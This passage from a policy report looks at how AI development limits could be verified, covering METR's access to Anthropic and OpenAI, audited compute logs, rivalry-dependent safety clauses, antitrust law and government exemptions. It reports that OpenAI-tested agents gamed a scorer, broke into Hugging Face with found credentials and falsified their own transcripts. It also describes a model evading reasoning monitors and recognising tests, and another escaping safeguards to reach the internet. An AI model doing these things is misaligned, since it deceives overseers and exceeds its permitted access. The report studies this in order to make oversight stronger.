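Most of the simulated cheats also did not adapt. Kimpson did not adjust the disguises after seeing how the detector responded. Rahman and Tajdari's attackers did adapt, but they used standard AI software and did not write their own low-level programs for the chips. A government with years to prepare could adapt, write such programs, and rehearse against copies of the inspectors' equipment. It might also use different hardware. All the chip measurements came from Nvidia products, but a treaty with China would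 have to cover Huawei's chips, and inspectors would need trustworthy reference recordings from those too.

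## What outside evaluators have been able to see inside AI companies

A power meter might show that a company trained a model, but not whether the company tested it properly, protected its weights or reported accidents. To check those things, someone has to read the company's records and question its staff. Several AI companies now let outsiders do some of this, most often METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

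Outside evaluators usually get narrow access. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it could run the model for ten working days but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the public summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could use their most capable internal models and see the unedited reasoning that the models write as they work.

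### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A government that wanted to limit the pace of AI development would need this kind of measurement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

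The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training, computing power and staffing, and the results of employee surveys. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This finding applies to well-specified tasks, whose results can be graded. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that it is unclear how far it extends to messier real-world work.

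The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

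Access to internal data still made a difference. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) The unreleased models' scores made a lasting acceleration look more likely.

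METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of it. An inspector who tracked only training compute would therefore have missed most of the change, so any pacing agreement that relies on compute alone has a serious weakness.

Staff estimates are a poor substitute for the records. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

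### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports.

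Other experts might have read the same documents differently. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous about the main conclusion.

In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

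METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August Anthropic had published a risk report that put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version, according to Brinsa, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative for the public.

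METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

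If the true figure was 1.97, the public statement was accurate, and an auditor who checked only for accuracy would have passed it. METR could tell how close the figure was to two because it had read the private estimate. A rule that requires companies to report on their own risks should therefore also give the verifier the private version.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. Afterwards, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

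In the test, ExploitGym, agents had to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared a store of software packages. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task started leaving messages there by creating folders, and other agents found them. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

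The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly, a check OpenAI had not set up. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and by the afternoon of 11 July the agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Around 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

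The investigators could establish all this because OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in six days.

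OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for the investigators but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They substantially revised their account each time. Inspectors who had only the first visit would have had a much less complete picture.

OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover earlier message boards that agents had used during training since May, or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate, which are the two things an inspector checking a security standard would most want to know.

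The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was not available to its own researchers either.

The agents also tampered with the evidence by developing a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. All the cases it noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed more skilful tampering.

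The verification designs described earlier mostly do not address this problem. They guard against an operator that falsifies its records, but here the AI falsified them without the operator's knowledge. A cryptographic commitment would not help if the record was already false when the operator committed to it. The recording equipment would have to be kept where the agents could not reach it.

METR's reliance on OpenAI's invitation also affected the report. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited METR to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private report. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with AI companies, and that not wanting to discourage future invitations influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions and considers the exercise an excellent precedent.

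### Evaluators who stay

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a more permanent arrangement as the first step in a wider plan for pacing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) suggested that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. They would also help assess how the company trains its models, since a test of the finished model may come too late. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other leading developers.

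The arrangement is modeled on banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's employees. The comparison is useful, but it makes the evaluators seem more independent than they are. Bank supervisors work for a public authority with legal powers, and a bank cannot dismiss them if it dislikes their findings. Anthropic, by contrast, chose its own evaluators and negotiated what they may publish.

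Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees now have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting company Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic and the other companies that signed a White House accord have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

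Anthropic wants its evaluators to be experts in testing advanced models and to hold no equity in the company. Few organisations have that expertise, so the same small group may end up assessing most of the industry.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak recalled being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also fear that the way OpenAI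 spoke about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. Either way, employees at other companies now have reason to wonder what they may tell an evaluator. A safety standard could reduce that uncertainty by listing in advance what staff may tell inspectors, which would also protect the company from careless disclosures.

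Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly come close to an agreement to test each other's models. A competitor has the necessary skills and little reason to be lenient, but it has a strong interest in learning how the other's models work. Such an exchange would therefore resemble inspections between rival states more closely than anything METR has done.

### Auditing what a company does with its chips

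Evaluators could more easily check a pacing commitment if companies kept standard records of how they use their chips. Lifland's proposal for audited compute reports requires such records, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what the records should contain. A company would enter every workload in a database, with the type of chip, the time, the chip-hours used, and other details that depend on the kind of work.

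| Kind of work | What else the company would log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner, its code and data, the agent that started it, and any jobs or agents that it started |
| Answering customers | The customer's account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the company trains on it |
| Internal use of models | The same details, plus any research jobs that the model launched |
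| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the amount of text, and the workload it watches |

The company would also keep transcripts, except for customers whose text it has agreed not to retain. Activity could be hidden in those customers' accounts, since an auditor could not read what the model had done for them.

AI classifiers and human reviewers would then separate research that makes AI more capable from everything else. Dean and Larsen would count a project as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This reduces the temptation to relabel mixed projects as safety research, although they admit that the boundary is hard to define. Capabilities work includes data preparation, experiments on new algorithms, the training of stronger models, and any use of AI inside the company that supports these activities.

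Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the share of its compute that goes to each use, along with its methods and an estimate of the error, and an independent auditor would verify them. In Dean and Larsen's example, pacing reduces the share used for capabilities work from 66 to 20 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent.

The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute went to capabilities work, 30 picks would have about a 96 percent chance of including some of it, though the auditor would still have to recognise it from the description.

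Dean and Larsen consider their basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to exploit its loopholes. They worry most about computing power used outside the company's own records and capabilities work that the company has classed as something else. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 percent, even under significant pressure to cheat. The system is only a proposal, so this estimate should carry much less weight than a measured error rate.

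If the 6 percent refers to a company's total compute, how much it matters depends on the rule. A company could report that it used 15 percent of its compute for capabilities work when it actually used 21 percent. The auditor could easily distinguish that company from one that used 66 percent, but not from one that kept to a 15 percent limit.

Larger companies could more easily hide a training run that exceeds the cap. The operator with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, and the 6 percent margin of error is about 53 million, less than the 69 million that a forbidden run needs. An operator with a million chips could hide more than seven such runs within the same margin.

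Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal liability, for instance as part of a company's financial reporting, which would make deception riskier for executives. They expect directors to check the figures more carefully if they could be punished for errors. But they accept that executives might still lie or be deceived by their employees, and they say in their summary that they are not very confident in any particular detail.

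### When a model recognises the test

Many safety standards would also depend on tests of the models themselves. A test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model would take a forbidden action in 5 percent of real tasks. In 200 realistic tests, it would do so ten times on average, and the chance of seeing no forbidden actions would be less than 1 in 20,000. If the model recognises 90 percent of the tests and behaves well in those, the average falls to one and the chance of seeing none rises to 37 percent. If it recognises every test and behaves well, it will pass them all, however many there are.

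OpenAI's recent results show how hard such scores can be to interpret. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the company's new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

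GPT-6.2 Astra may really behave better at work, or it may more often recognise that the workplace is simulated, and the score is consistent with either explanation. Reading the model's reasoning can help if it writes down its suspicion that it is being tested, but a model could act on that suspicion without writing it down.

A model that knows it is being tested may still behave badly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cheated because they knew an automatic scorer would grade them. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents in its data were clearly interested in altering their transcripts. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer, not people.

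Evaluators can rely less on staged tests by studying what models did in real work. An embedded team could randomly choose which tasks to examine after the models had finished them, so neither the company nor the models would have advance notice. The sample would show how the models usually behave, but it might contain none of the rare situations that safety tests are designed to create.

### Inspectors from a rival state

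METR's assessment at Anthropic is a practical example of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described in arms control. Anthropic thought most of the evidence that best answered the question would also help a competitor. If the company would not show it to a parliamentary committee in a friendly country, it would hardly show it to inspectors from China. A Chinese developer would have the same objection to American inspectors.

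Readers who trust METR can accept its conclusion without seeing the evidence. A rival government would have little reason to trust an American non-profit that an American company had invited in. It would want the records to be checked by its own experts, or by a joint team whose members could check each other's work. A short public verdict might be enough from a joint team, but its members would still leave with whatever they had learned.

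The companies also cooperated, at least in part. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) acknowledged that METR's practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Evaluators have gained far more access since then, but they still mostly see what a company agrees to show them. A government hiding a forbidden project could prepare false records, keep the people who knew about it away from the interviews, and refuse to extend a visit when inspectors noticed gaps.

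Inspectors would also become targets for attackers. METR (2026) reports two security incidents at METR in the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An inspectorate that held the secrets of several countries' AI developers would attract more capable attackers.

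Some of these methods would transfer to treaty inspections. A treaty could give inspectors the right to say publicly, as METR did, that an operator had withheld evidence and whether their conclusion depended on it. It could let them return if the first records were incomplete. It could also require developers to commit cryptographically to their private risk reports when they publish the shorter versions, so that nobody could rewrite the originals undetected before an inspection.

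Audited compute records are the most promising of these methods for a treaty. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish how they allocate all their compute, but under a treaty the auditor could instead report only whether capabilities work had stayed below the agreed share. Someone both governments trusted would still have to read descriptions of each developer's research to determine that.

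## How competition has affected developers' safety commitments

An embedded evaluator can check whether a company keeps its safety promises, but the company can change those promises. The race models imply that it will be most tempted to change them when a close rival takes fewer precautions. Several leading developers have planned for that situation in writing.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

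OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests its models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and decides which safeguards they need. In April 2025 OpenAI revised it to take account of competitors' behaviour. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

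The news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes OpenAI's conditions for making such an adjustment. OpenAI would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed" and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than a rival's.

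Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99 percent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters block 80 percent. Criminals would prefer the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its own rate to 90 percent would add little risk and still leave its model better protected than the rival's. If every developer followed the same clause, none could be the first to weaken its safeguards, because each would have to stay more protective than some other developer. But one capable developer without such a rule could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards towards its own level. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the clause's conditions were met.

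The same revision gave automated tests a larger role, so that testing could keep up with more frequent model improvements. OpenAI attributed this to advances in reasoning models rather than to competition, and said its experts would still do slower, deeper assessments.

Anthropic had adopted a similar clause earlier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was less specific. In it, the company said it might follow its own protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones, since one company's precautions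 would do little for society by themselves.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This is the clearest case of competition weakening a commitment, because Anthropic gave its rivals' likely conduct as a reason for withdrawing the pledge.

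All three companies assume that one developer's restraint achieves little if another creates the same danger anyway. That assumption is reasonable for misuse, since criminals can choose the least protected model, but less convincing for accidents. If three companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a model, the chance of at least one accident is about 14 percent. If one company cuts its risk to 1 percent, that chance falls to about 11 percent, even if the other two change nothing.

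The clauses are evidence of what companies think they might do under pressure, but OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 looks more like the opposite. On 18 August it announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that new safeguards were guiding how fast it developed models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

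OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power required, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that increase applied to all of a company's work and the company had no spare chips, a 30-day job would take 36 days. A company that cared only about speed would not accept that delay. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, and the company may have acted because of the damage to its reputation and the chance of another incident, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

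The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Until the dispute is resolved, the report is poor evidence that OpenAI cut its safety work.

The law now limits how far companies can relax some of their safety rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices match requirements in California and the European Union, and says that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. A company trying to keep up with a rival could drop those extra practices most easily.

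### From an employees' letter to a proposed speed limit

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The think tank IFP found empirical support for one of the letter's three claims, that companies are close to fully automating AI research. It judged that the other two, that this would be dangerous and that preparing to pace it is a good response, rested more on qualitative arguments.

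The letter suggests that many employees doubted their companies could solve the problem alone, since the employees took it to the government. It says little about how the companies behave.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic accepted on its own were the first of three steps in Amodei's September essay. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He argued that coordinated pacing would provide this time without companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead.

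Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Their responses did not commit them to anything, though. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a Carnegie Endowment discussion, Leicht and Singer (2026) saw little substantive engagement from the rest of the industry. Companies had not agreed whether pacing should limit what models can do, how much compute goes into developing them, or how a company divides its resources between research and customers. Leicht thought almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer refused to take part.

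President Trump showed no interest in slowing down. On 29 September, Anthropic and five other companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

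In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei asks Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. He also writes that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then.

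*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists several other measures. Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. It would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into better models.

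OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

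| Measure | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic alone | METR's team began work in October |
| Later start to training the next models | Anthropic alone | Under way, until January or later |
| Pause on general releases | Anthropic alone | In effect until classifiers improve |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for research | Anthropic alone | Adopted as an experiment |
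| Delay in training after a security failure | OpenAI alone | Carried out in September |
| Shared standards and limits on pace | Competing companies, with government help | Proposed; the White House accord covers only controls, audits and oversight |
| Speed limit in law | US Congress | Proposed |
| Limits that include China | Governments | Not agreed |

Companies have therefore acted on measures they could take alone, while those that depend on rivals are still proposals. This fits the claim that competition makes cooperation difficult, but it also shows that companies have taken some measures despite competition.

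### How much the companies gave up

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic led by three months and its rivals continued at full speed, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. Constantin reports that the day before the essay, one of those rivals, Google DeepMind, publicly credited AI's role in improving itself for a leap in its Gemini models.

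The waiting period is a better measure of how much competition weakens safety commitments. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to the Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter as long. If a company trained a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of capabilities research for about 15 percent of the time until the next one, compared with two-thirds to nearly all of that time under the wait Amodei wants.

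Anthropic is doing much less alone than it thinks every company should do, as the race models would predict. Competition may not be the reason, though, since Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that could grow longer. If Anthropic extends the wait while its rivals adopt nothing similar, that would be good evidence against the view that companies cannot hold back when they face competition.

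Anthropic's slowdown may serve its own interests, so it does not prove that the company has put safety ahead of them. In the basic race model, a leader can take more precautions as its lead grows, and Karpf observed in September that Anthropic was winning. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A rule that held every company to the same pace would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. Amodei makes nearly the same point when he argues for pacing, promising that coordination would not sacrifice commercial advantage.

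Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after it announced the delay, having fallen below their initial price the week before. This is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because other news may also have affected the price that morning, but they did not rush to sell. They may have expected safer models to sell better, or thought that six weeks would make little difference to the company's long-term profits.

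Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less sure in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

Outsiders would find it hard to check how much Anthropic gave up by delaying training for six weeks, because the delay is measured against a schedule that only the company knew. An evaluator with access to the company's records could confirm that training did not start in November, but would need plans written before the decision to delay to know whether it would have started then. If companies regularly filed their training plans with an auditor, they would find it harder to present an ordinary delay as a safety measure.

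### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, told the two companies that, since they are the frontier, they should slow down and stop asking for anything in return. He said they should stop pretending that the government has to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

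Sacks has a point, because Anthropic needed nobody's permission for most of what it has done. A company that asks for a law before it will do anything deserves some suspicion. But Sacks also said the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the companies to "agree not to build it", and antitrust law becomes a problem when competitors make that kind of agreement.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Any company may decide alone to delay a model, but if three companies promise each other to delay their models, customers lose the benefit of competition between them. Courts are especially hard on competitors who agree to limit what they produce. The European Union's equivalent rule expressly covers agreements that limit technical development, although it allows exceptions.

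Good intentions are a weak defence under US antitrust law when competitors agree not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that a group of competitors could not overrule it. Companies that agreed to slow AI development would be making a similar argument if they defended the agreement by saying that racing is dangerous.

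The legal risk depends on what developers agree to do. Sharing research on how to make models safer should be fairly easy to defend, since it need not limit what anyone sells. Agreeing on release dates or on how much compute to use for new models would be much riskier, and even exchanging such plans could be risky. An auditor could reduce the risk from exchanging plans by telling each developer only whether the others had kept an agreed limit, but the limit itself could still be illegal.

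A law could require companies to slow down without their having to make an agreement with each other. Companies are allowed to jointly ask Congress for such a law, which helps to explain why Amodei's second essay concentrates on legislation. Leicht and Singer likewise think the government would have to remove barriers to coordination and put any industry consensus into law, so that no company could defect. They also mention an argument that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating, which would make even an informal understanding risky while the White House opposed it.

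Sacks would instead rely on market pressure and product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products cause. Since 9 December 2026 the European Union has treated standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. This approach has the advantages of needing no agreement between rivals and making a careless competitor pay for its own risks.

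Liability works less well for the largest disasters. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company only a fraction of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. Courts also act only after the harm is done. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but insufficient.

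IFP suggests that no such regulation should systematically put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. The clauses in the safety frameworks exist because voluntary rules tend to do this. A company that keeps strict safeguards bears their full cost, while a rival without them can take its customers.

### Safety as a selling point

Competition can also push companies to be more careful. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others to match them. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so.

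This mechanism is plausible because a few skilled researchers matter a great deal to these companies, but the evidence comes from the head of the company that benefits. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may give whatever reasons they think their interviewers want to hear, which would give its rivals a false idea of why people choose it.

Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off, because rivals then copy both the safety practices and the speed, and even the best practices are still far from good enough. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can get rivals to improve their safety practices from second place. A company that believed this could slow down more than Anthropic has and still expect to influence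 its rivals.

Reputation is also better at encouraging practices that job candidates and customers can see. They can tell whether a company publishes risk reports or invites METR in, but they are much less likely to learn that it shortened a test to meet a deadline. Audits could therefore strengthen the race to the top by making shortcuts like this more visible.

### A domestic slowdown and China

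Even a well-designed American agreement would bind only American companies. Days after Amodei's first essay, China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls to pace AI development as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this response reflects geopolitics, including China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy. Singer also thinks Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

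Amodei rejects a complete halt because he does not want an authoritarian state to build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds to concerns about China by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter chip controls. By this reasoning, the acceptable length of a slowdown depends on the size of the US lead.

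Raschka calculated a three-month gap between the best Chinese open-weight model and the best public American ones. If every American developer lost six weeks and Chinese developers lost none, that gap would shrink by about half. Anthropic's delay alone would change the American lead much less, because other American companies are close behind Anthropic.

Chinese developers might also slow down somewhat if American ones did. IFP wants US agencies to help companies counter distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. A developer that depends on distillation would have less to learn from if the leading developers released nothing new. Nobody has shown how much of China's progress comes from distillation, so it would be a mistake to base a policy on Chinese developers slowing down.

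Chinese companies also sometimes choose safety over capability. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

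Moonshot gave up only a little of the model's score, and the model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Anyone who downloads the weights could also try to restore the missing skills by fine-tuning. But Moonshot accepted the lower score in a competitive market, without a treaty requiring it to. Because the weights are public, American researchers can measure the model's hacking ability themselves, although they would have to rely on Moonshot's account of what the score would otherwise have been.

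## What governments keep secret and what they have agreed to share

A company can open its records to outsiders only as far as its government allows. Governments also do their own AI work, and the rules they have written for AI mostly exempt it.

### Where AI laws stop

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. A company that sells the same system to an army and to hospitals still has to follow the Act, because the system is not exclusively for those purposes.

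The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in the same year. Under Article 3, "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" of the convention. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The United States helped negotiate the convention and signed it. China took no part in the negotiations.

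American federal rules make a similar division. In April 2025 the White House budget office required safeguards for federal agencies' use of AI, but exempted national security systems and the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department has its own public directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". President Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security in October 2024, but it came with a classified annex, so outsiders could not read the whole policy or check whether agencies followed it.

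China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. They do not cover institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public, so they exclude military laboratories, although they do not mention them. Under China's Data Security Law, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, writes separate rules for military data.

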